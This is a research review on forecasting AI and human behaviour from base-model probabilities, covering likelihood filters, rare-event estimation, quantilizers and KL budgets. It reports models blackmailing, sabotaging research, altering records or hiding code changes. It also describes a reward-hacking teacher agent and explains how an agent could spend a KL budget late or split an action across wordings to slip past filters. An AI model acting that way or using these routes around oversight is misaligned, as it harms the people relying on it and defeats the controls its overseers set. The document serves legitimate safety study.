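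In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had improved the Claude character more than the model's general expectations about AIs. Misbehaviour was still common under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it some ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This is good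 evidence that expectations from pretraining contribute to what agents do. It is weaker evidence that those expectations originally caused the problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

These stories succeeded, whereas Tice and colleagues got weak results from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models and stories that included the characters' reasons for acting well. Tice and colleagues suggest that their own models may have been too small to apply what they learned from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

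Claude Opus 4.5, which had this kind of training along with other improvements, scored 0% on the original tests. But frontier models can still misbehave in new situations. In July 2026, Anthropic described other simulated tasks in which they altered records or hid a code change.

Marks and colleagues think personas could become a poorer guide to AI behaviour if developers train AI systems for settings far from anything in human text, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. They also point out that descriptions of earlier AI systems keep entering the training data, so later models have more to draw on. When a future base model predicts what an AI designing its successor would do, it may therefore rely less on fiction and more on records of how earlier systems behaved, including when they misbehaved.

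## How well models predict people's choices in tasks new to the model

Nobody can check a forecast of how people would act in a situation no human has faced, because there are no choices to compare it with. The closest available test is whether the model can predict people's choices in tasks that they have done but it has not seen.

Predictions are usually scored by cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, averaged over people's choices alone. Lower scores are better, and in a task with two options, a model that gives each option equal probability scores 0.69. Like the pretraining loss, this score is a very poor measure of whether a model also gives probability to actions that people never take.

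### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their dataset, Psych-101, records the results of 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. A typical transcript explains the rules for two slot machines, then lists the machine the participant chose each time and the reward.

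They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts and named the result Centaur. The training loss counted only the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict people's behaviour rather than the wording of instructions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists the pretrained Llama as Centaur's starting point, so comparing the two also shows how well a base model predicts people.

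The first test used participants whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101:

- A familiar game about spaceships searching for treasure had a new cover story about magic carpets.
- A slot-machine game had three machines. Psych-101 included games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three.
- A set of logic questions came from a domain that the researchers had deliberately left out.

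The table gives the scores. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment. For the new tasks, the researchers fitted these models to the most similar experiment in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
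| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Without special training, Llama predicted new participants' choices almost as well as the specialised models. With three machines it did much better than the specialised model, whose score was close to 1.10, the score for random guessing. But in the magic-carpet game it gave people's choices a typical probability of 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On six more unseen tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur clearly beat Llama on five, and the difference on the sixth was small enough to be due to chance.

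Centaur's score for new participants is 0.14 lower than Llama's, so people's choices contain at least 0.14 nats of regularity per choice that Llama doesn't capture. An agent that behaved exactly like the participants would diverge from Llama by at least 14 nats over a hundred choices. A KL budget of 10 nats would be too small for the agent to act like a person for that long, although it would allow the agent to take with certainty an action that Llama gives a one-in-22,026 chance.

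It is less clear how new these tasks were to Llama. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that it had memorised the transcripts and found none, but their check can't rule out that Llama was trained on papers describing how people usually behave in such experiments.

### Criticisms of Centaur

Much of Centaur's success seems to come from patterns in each participant's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the earlier choices. An analysis by Binz and colleagues also supports this, since Centaur matched but did not beat the specialised models in two experiments where it predicted each choice separately.

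Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, and Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But the transcript still showed a participant ignoring the order, and a good forecaster would expect that to continue. A more telling result is that Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when the text contained only the earlier choices. It did best with the original text, so it makes some use of the task description.

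This reliance on earlier choices is a problem when a model acts for itself, because the earlier choices are then its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this with two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped rates after 50 turns. A model that expects everyone to repeat their last choice can predict most turns correctly, but if it plays alone it may never switch machines. Centaur predicted choices better than an assistant version of Llama did, but when it played alone it reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The predicted choices came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so this part of the study is only indirect evidence about human behaviour.

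The two groups also disagree about a task that tests how people explore. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the main effect the task was designed to show, that people explore more when they have more turns left. They also found that a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and playing like them on a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101.

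The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Psych-101 includes a digit-memory experiment, but training on it did not teach Centaur the general limit on how many digits people can recall. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such results to the model's lack of basic human constraints. They are a harmless example of what Cohen and colleagues fear, which is that a model trained to imitate people will give high probability to something people don't do.

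Other critics object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Binz agreed, in an interview with The New York Times (2025), that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind. He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories, and said his team was making the dataset five times larger. A safety scheme can use predictions without a theory, but a theory would give some reason to trust the predictions in untested conditions. The Centaur team had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's results when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said in the article that the wider research programme was "not refuted", since Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks.

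### Predicting play in newly invented games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on games they had invented, because a model can't have read the results of an experiment that hasn't happened yet.

The study started from a published game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best response to a request for 20 is therefore 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. In the original experiment, 32% of people chose 17, 30% chose 18 and 12% chose 19. GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of its runs.

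Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts, most of which described how many steps ahead a person thinks, and found the mix of prompts that best reproduced the human choices in this game. To see whether the mix worked in other games, they varied the rules to define 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random. They recorded the models' choices before recruiting 4,500 people to play. The final analysis covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games.

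On average, the mix gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did. It also did better than two standard theories of strategic play. But it gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess over the available numbers, so plain GPT-4o did worse than the uniform guess by a factor of about 1.26. GPT-4o had concentrated its probability on a few choices, and people often made others.

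GPT-4o is an assistant, so a base model might have spread its probability more widely. Binz and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. They compared the base Llama with three versions fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning, and none of the three predicted the participants in Psych-101 better than the base model.

The study also shows that choices depend on who is playing. Manning and Horton had online workers play close copies of the published game, which college students had originally played, and the workers' most common choices differed from the students'. In two of these copies, the mix of prompts predicted the workers' choices better than the students' choices in the original game did. An imitator of a trusted policy can have the same problem if the people in its data differ from the people its designers trust.

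### Typical choices and rare ones

A model can match average human judgments without matching how much people vary. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. This shows that the model ranks the scenarios much as people do, but the correlation doesn't measure how much people disagreed about each scenario.

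Centaur captured some of the variation between people. In the spaceship game, some participants plan ahead, some repeat choices that earned a reward, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players included all three types.

Predictions about rare actions are much harder to test. If a model assigns a 1% probability to an action nobody takes, its average score worsens by only about 0.01, a fourteenth of the gap between Llama and Centaur. Most of these experiments also limit participants to a short list of answers, such as pressing one of two keys, which rules out actions like bribing the experimenter or rewriting the software that counts the points.

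In 14% of the invented games, at least one person chose a number that none of the 100 simulated players had chosen. Since about three people played each game, at least about one in twenty human choices was missing from the simulations. To avoid infinitely bad scores for such choices, Manning and Horton assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time, which gives every option in a ten-option game a probability of at least 2%. This is a reasonable way to compare models on common choices, but it hides the difference between an action to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand and one to which it gives one in a billion.

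These studies moderately support using a model's probabilities to forecast human behaviour when a task recombines familiar parts, particularly after the model has been trained on similar human data. The refund for the piano at the wrong houseboat is one such task. The support is much weaker for an AI system designing its successor. Manning and Horton's statistical guarantee covers the 883,320 games because they sampled from them at random, but nobody can randomly sample human behaviour in situations that humans can't be in. In those situations, the model may also be predicting what an AI would do rather than what a person would do.

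### A test that would carry further

A better test would put people in situations they could face but have not faced before, and let them act freely. For example, researchers could build a simulated company where participants work as system administrators with real money at stake. They could vary who is watching, what the participant has access to and what has just gone wrong, then draw several hundred combinations at random. They would record the probabilities from a base model and its assistant version before any participant began. They would also need to have each model act alone in the same situations, to see whether its behaviour drifts once the history consists of its own actions.

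The number of participants limits what such a test can show about rare actions. If n people face a situation and none takes an action, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that people take an action less than once in 1,000 times therefore requires about 3,000 people. The rates that correspond to KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats would require about 66,000 and 1.5 billion people. Researchers could reach the smaller sample sizes by defining broad classes of action in advance, such as taking money or switching off a log, and combining the results from many situations. This would give an average rate for each class but could miss a situation in which the rate is much higher.

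Researchers should also check for actions that only the model takes. An action might be missing from the human record only because the sample was small, so they would need a second group of people as a control. Suppose 12% of the second group's actions have no match in the first group's record, compared with 30% of an equal number of the model's actions. A model that imitated people perfectly would also score about 12%, so the other 18 percentage points would estimate how much probability the model gives to actions people rarely or never take.

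Researchers could then order the situations from familiar to strange and check whether the model's errors grow with strangeness. In the strangest situations, they could test whether engineers asked to design an AI system's successor behave like engineers asked to imagine being that system.

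## From the probability of a text to the probability of an action

A base model computes probabilities only for particular texts, so the probability that a system administrator takes money is the sum of the probabilities of every text in which the administrator takes it. A filter that looks up the probability of one text measures a different quantity, and the two can differ enormously.

### One action, many wordings

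Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of the probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and may therefore rank "Whirlpool bath" below "Puddle". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower one. Even "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM", as reasons for a bar closing, differed in probability by a factor of about 55.

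Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each answer's probability in context by its probability after a generic opening, such as the word "because" alone. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a test of everyday causes and effects from 85.2% to 89.2%. The method is sensible for choosing between listed answers but poor for judging whether an action is normal. Suppose a theft has a probability of one in a million in this situation and one in a billion in general, while an apology has 0.2 here and 0.1 in general. The theft's ratio is 1,000 and the apology's is 2, so the method ranks the theft higher even though the apology is far more probable in this situation.

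Adding up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning is safer than relying on a single wording. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which one prompt yields probabilities of 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while an equivalent prompt yields 0.20 and 0.40. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would allow only "urgent review" in the first case and only "immediate escalation" in the second, although the shared meaning has a probability of 0.60 in both. Dixon also warns that 0.60 is still a probability of language, and that converting it into the probability that the patient needs urgent care requires a separate calibration against known cases.

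Nobody can list every wording of an action, but a partial list puts bounds on the action's probability. If the known ways of ordering a deletion add up to 0.004 and the known ways of doing something else add up to 0.986, the unlisted texts make up the remaining 0.01, so the probability of deletion is between 0.004 and 0.014. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses similar reasoning to show that unlisted wordings cannot change a model's answer when their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options.

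Splitting an action's probability among many wordings does not make the action harder for an agent to reach. In the full-disk example, the text "Delete the logs" has a probability of 0.001, and deletion in any wording has a probability of 0.01. An agent that always writes "Delete the logs" diverges from the base model by 6.9 nats. The divergence is only 4.6 nats if the agent always chooses deletion but varies its wording in the same proportions as the base model does.

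### Why the most likely answer can be no answer

Because longer texts are less probable, a long answer starts at a disadvantage. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found an extreme case of this in machine translation. Translation programs usually use beam search, which keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it. Since adding tokens can only lower the probability, their program could safely drop any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

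The model's most probable German translation was the empty string for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with ten partial translations never returned an empty string, but it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. The system produced good translations partly because its search often missed the most probable output.

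Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, also found that the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base language model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on instructions or chat.

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a serious fault in the model, but Yoshida and colleagues show that a perfect model could behave the same way. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and that with probability ε the training data contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, and each bad output has a probability of ε/10. A bad output is the most probable text when ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If ε is one in a trillion, a model that has learned the data perfectly will rank a bad output first but produce one only once in a trillion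 samples.

This fits what they observed. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact, which leaves few ways to answer. So the empty string's high rank says very little about how often the model would stay silent. (An agent that Cohen and colleagues trained with rewards did learn to give empty replies, but that was a result of optimisation.)

### Typical texts

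A biased coin shows why the most probable outcome can be unrepresentative. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses one that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.08%. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less probable. But there are 38,760 such sequences, and the chance of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads in any order is over 53%.

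Information theorists call the sequences with roughly the expected share of heads the *typical set*. Nearly all long sequences of flips fall in it, although each one is improbable. Similarly, most of what people write has a tiny probability, but it is ordinary because its −ln P is close to the entropy, which is the average −ln P for texts of that kind.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, tested this idea on stories and news summaries. They generated texts from language models in several ways and had people rate them. For human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts, −ln P clustered around the model's entropy. Poorly rated texts tended to be too probable, even per token, so their length was not the only reason.

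An unusually high probability can therefore be a warning sign, and a filter with only a lower threshold misses it. Adding an upper threshold would catch some dull or repetitive output, but it would do little against misconduct in ordinary prose, because a competent fraudulent invoice contains about as much information as an honest one.

### How a likelihood threshold errs

The table compares three responses to the full disk. The first is a careful 60-token message that archives the old logs, checks the copy and tells their owner. Each token has a probability of 0.5. The second is "Delete the logs", whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, as before. The third gives that command once for each of fifty servers. After the first command, the text has a 10% chance of going on to a second, and from then on each token has a probability of 0.99. The figures in the last column,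 which adds up the probabilities of all wordings, are invented.

| Response | Tokens | Probability of this text | Average probability per token | Probability of the action in any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful archiving | 60 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Deletion | 3 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Deletion on fifty servers | 150 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.93 | 0.0005 |

A filter that blocks every text with a probability below one in a million blocks the careful message and allows both kinds of deletion. No other threshold helps, because the careful message is the least probable of the three.

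The usual correction is to score texts by their average probability per token (here the geometric mean). A threshold of 0.3 then allows the careful message and blocks the single deletion, but it also allows the fifty deletions, which get the best score in the table. The repeated commands are easy to predict, so their high probabilities outweigh the first command's low probability. A single decisive word can also have little effect on the average. If one token changes "archived" to "deleted" in the careful message, and that token has a probability of one in 10,000, the average falls only from 0.50 to 0.43.

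Stahlberg and Byrne saw a milder form of this problem. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length corrected the lengths, but the highest-scoring translations were still slightly worse than those from ordinary beam search. Security filters have a similar weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter based on per-token probabilities caught gibberish attacks very well but did poorly against attacks in readable language. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger the filter because they are hard to predict.

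A threshold of 5% on the last column would sort the three responses correctly. To argue from "likely" to "acceptable", somebody has to estimate the numbers in that column.

### Estimating the probability of an action

The direct method is to let the model respond many times and count the responses that carry out the action. If 100 of 10,000 responses delete the logs, the probability is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The count includes deletions however they are worded, provided that a person or program can recognise them.

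Estimating the probability of a rare action requires many responses, as it did with human participants. A model can easily produce the 66,000 responses that correspond to a budget of 10 nats, but it can hardly produce the 1.5 billion for 20 nats. The classifier must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and the true rate of the action is one in 22,026, about 22 of every 23 flagged responses will be false alarms.

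Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of responses with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the copy and correct for the change. If p is the original model's probability for a response x, q is the copy's, and h(x) is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others, the estimate from n samples is

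P(harm) ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the copy. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of about 0.0005, so the estimate is about 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answer.

In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues also showed why single answers are misleading. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. But after 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

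The smallest estimates are less reliable. For one request, the method put Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. The formula is correct on average, but if the unsafe copy rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model can produce, a single run will probably miss it and give too low an estimate. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before they answer.

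### Probabilities across many situations

A deployed model is used in many situations, so developers also want to know how often it will take a bad action across all of them. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this question. They tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when given random inputs, such as random strings of Python code. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

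"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on tiny Transformers with one, two or four layers, using tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Those probabilities were measured by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, but each estimation method was allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually never produce the chosen token.

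Two of the methods used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to favour the target token. Another, a form of *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need an input that produces the token. It splits the model's final internal vector into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this method, and both beat ordinary sampling.

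Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when examples are too hard to find. An extreme case would be a model that computed a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. However, the assumption of independence can be wrong. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that the internal activity of language models has heavy tails, which mainly leads to overestimates of the probability of rare events.

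These experiments cover the range of probabilities relevant to a budget of 20 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-485-million action certain. But they test only single tokens in very small models, while a harmful action by an agent may take thousands of tokens and several interactions with its environment.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small set of queries to a large one. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the bad behaviour, then look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln p for the riskiest query should follow a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to larger n.

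Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have a probability of failure, p, of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failure could still expect the worst of 100,000 to fail about once in 60 attempts.

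Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the value for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Other forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries differed in the instructions that defined the assistant's job.

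In most of the tests on dangerous information, p was the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, so other wordings of the same information did not count. A smaller experiment avoided this by sampling whole answers and checking whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them, and the forecasts remained accurate. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could estimate p better for such forecasts, with less computation.

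### When the situation itself is new

Angell and colleagues' method needs only a prompt, so it can be applied to a situation that nobody has faced. Researchers could describe an AI system designing its successor and estimate how often a model would make the successor secretly loyal to itself. But the unsafe copy would have to produce the harmful action and the judge would have to recognise it, and both are harder when nobody knows what misconduct in that situation would look like.

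The answer may also depend heavily on the description. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 when the request used the word "belittle" instead of "make someone feel inferior". Researchers would therefore learn little from one prompt about a successor, and would need to test many descriptions and report the spread.

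Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues are weaker here, because they fit a line to how risk grows with the number of queries and assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports an experiment on prompts that try to extract passwords from a small model, with different families of prompts for fitting and for deployment. Before the model was trained to fail more predictably, the forecast was too low for the worst deployment prompt in 67 of 70 cases. The training reduced the error, but it included samples of the expected deployment prompts, so the experiment did not test unforeseen changes.

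Testing a model on real conversations still relies on the assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replays past conversations using a new model in place of the original. It gets good forecasts across several versions of GPT-5 but warns against relying on such forecasts after a step change in what models can do. Giving an assistant the tools to train its successor would be such a change.

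To include unfamiliar situations, Wu and Hilton suggest that developers define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible situation some probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic across that distribution. If tasks that involve designing a successor model have a total probability of one in a billion, and the estimated overall rate of catastrophic actions is one in a trillion, then the estimate implies a rate of at most one in 1,000 on those tasks.

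This guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate and the weights. One in a trillion is a thousand times smaller than the probability of the rarest output in Wu and Hilton's experiments. Someone also has to choose the weight of each kind of unprecedented situation, which is much like choosing the prior for an ideal Bayesian predictor. The limit of one in 1,000 is an average over successor-design tasks, so it would not protect against an agent that can steer towards the few tasks where the model is most likely to fail.

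## How selection and reinforcement learning amplify unlikely actions

If a base model takes some harmful action once in 10,000 responses, a person who samples a few hundred will probably never see it, but a program that searches the model's responses for high scores may find it quickly. The safety schemes built on base models are meant to limit how far such a search can raise an action's probability, and their limits differ by many orders of magnitude.

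### What each scheme guarantees

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each action in the best-scoring 1% of its base distribution 100 times as likely as before, and all other actions impossible. In general, no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If each action also does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out, the expected harm rises by at most the same factor, as MIRI explains in its post on Taylor's work. For example, if humans cause a disaster in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses their true distribution as its base causes a disaster in at most one decision out of 10,000.

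*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other method can achieve a higher expected score with the same worst-case limit on expected cost. Suppose an adversary chooses which actions carry a hidden cost, subject only to a limit on the humans' expected cost. The adversary would put all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the humans. An agent that raises any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q therefore has a higher worst-case expected cost than the quantilizer. Among agents that stay within that factor, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the factor allows.

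The guarantee can weaken quickly when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose a theft takes three steps and the base model gives each step a probability of 1 in 100, making the probability of the whole theft one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses among complete plans commits the theft at most once in 10,000 attempts. But if it quantilizes each step separately, it can make every step, and therefore the whole theft, certain. In its post, MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent.

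The post also argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if its base distribution gives such delegation very low probability. This offers little protection when an AI system has to design its successor, because building another agent is then the assigned task.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. If an action has a base probability of p and the highest score of all, the program chooses it whenever it appears at least once among the n samples:

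P(chosen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.0001, the program chooses the action about 9.5% of the time.

A KL budget limits an average instead of a maximum. If the base model gives an event a probability of p and the agent gives it a probability of P, a budget of K nats requires

P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln[(1 − P)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

When P is 1, this reduces to −ln p ≤ K, so with K at 10 nats, an action can become certain only if its original probability was at least 1 in 22,026. Rarer actions can still become common. The table shows the highest probability each scheme allows for an action with the top score.

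| Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 1,000 | KL budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 52% |

The comparison slightly favors the quantilizer, which at q = 0.01 diverges from its base distribution by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But even with a KL budget of 4.6 nats, an agent could take the one-in-a-million action 38% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer. The quantilizer limits the ratio of new to base probability for every action, while the budget limits only the average log of that ratio, so the agent can raise one action's probability enormously if it stays close to the model otherwise.

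The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is a poor guide to its risks. The usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far lower. If the model has only two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

A likelihood filter blocks actions whose probability under the model is below a threshold, but it doesn't limit how much an agent can amplify the actions that pass. The agent can raise the probability of any one of them to certainty.

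### Close to the model but far from the humans

All of these limits start from the base model's probabilities, but designers care how the agent compares with humans. In the full-disk example, an agent that copied the base model was infinitely far from the humans because it sometimes deleted logs that they would never delete. Cohen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that this can happen however small a probability the model gives such an action.

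A short calculation shows where the gap comes from. Let τ stand for the human policy, β for the base model and π for the agent. Then

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖β) + Σ π(a) ln[β(a)/τ(a)].

The last term measures how much the model overestimates each action, averaged over what the agent does. Pretraining keeps the model's errors small on average over what *humans* do, but an agent that seeks high scores can shift towards the actions that the model overestimates most, which gives them more weight in the agent's average.

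Suppose humans take some harmful action once in a million decisions and the model puts its probability at 1 in 1,000. This error adds only about 0.001 nats to KL(human‖base), so it barely affects the training loss. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the model by 6.9 nats and from the humans by 13.8. The error also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. With q = 0.01, the true limit on the harmful action is one in ten decisions, which is too high to be useful if the action is disastrous. Designers who trust the human figure would expect a limit of one in 10,000.

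### Saving the budget for later

A KL budget covers a whole episode, and the agent can choose when to use it. Copying the base model uses none of the budget, so an agent with a budget of 10 nats can copy it until something unprecedented happens, when Theorem 1 applies, and still have all 10 nats left.

Limiting how far an agent can diverge from the base model at each step would prevent a sudden jump, but small divergences add up if the agent keeps getting the opportunity to act. Suppose an agent may diverge by at most 0.01 nats per step, and the base model gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million at each step. The agent can raise that probability to about 0.16%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it takes the action at least once is then about 79%, compared with 0.1% for the base model.

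Cohen and colleagues define their divergence budget by the worst case over everything the agent might observe, whereas training usually averages the divergence over a set of prompts. With an average, an agent could diverge by 10 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and add only 0.01 nats to the total, and prompts about unprecedented situations are likely to be rare.

A KL *penalty* sets no fixed limit, since it only subtracts reward for each nat. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per nat, and switching to some strange behaviour uses 10 nats once and then earns an extra 0.01 points per step. The total penalty is 1 point. The switch earns only 0.5 points over 50 steps, so it lowers the total reward, but over 1,000 steps it earns 10 points and raises it. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a fixed penalty per token. Once their agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward,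 the penalty stopped mattering, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They used a strict budget for their experiment instead.

### The silent teacher

The experiment tested whether an agent would exploit a real language model as the theory predicts. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference for the KL budget. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the rating was the agent's reward for that exchange. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

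A happy student is plausibly a sign of good teaching, at least in ordinary conversations. But the reward had two loopholes. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and shorter messages allowed more replies.

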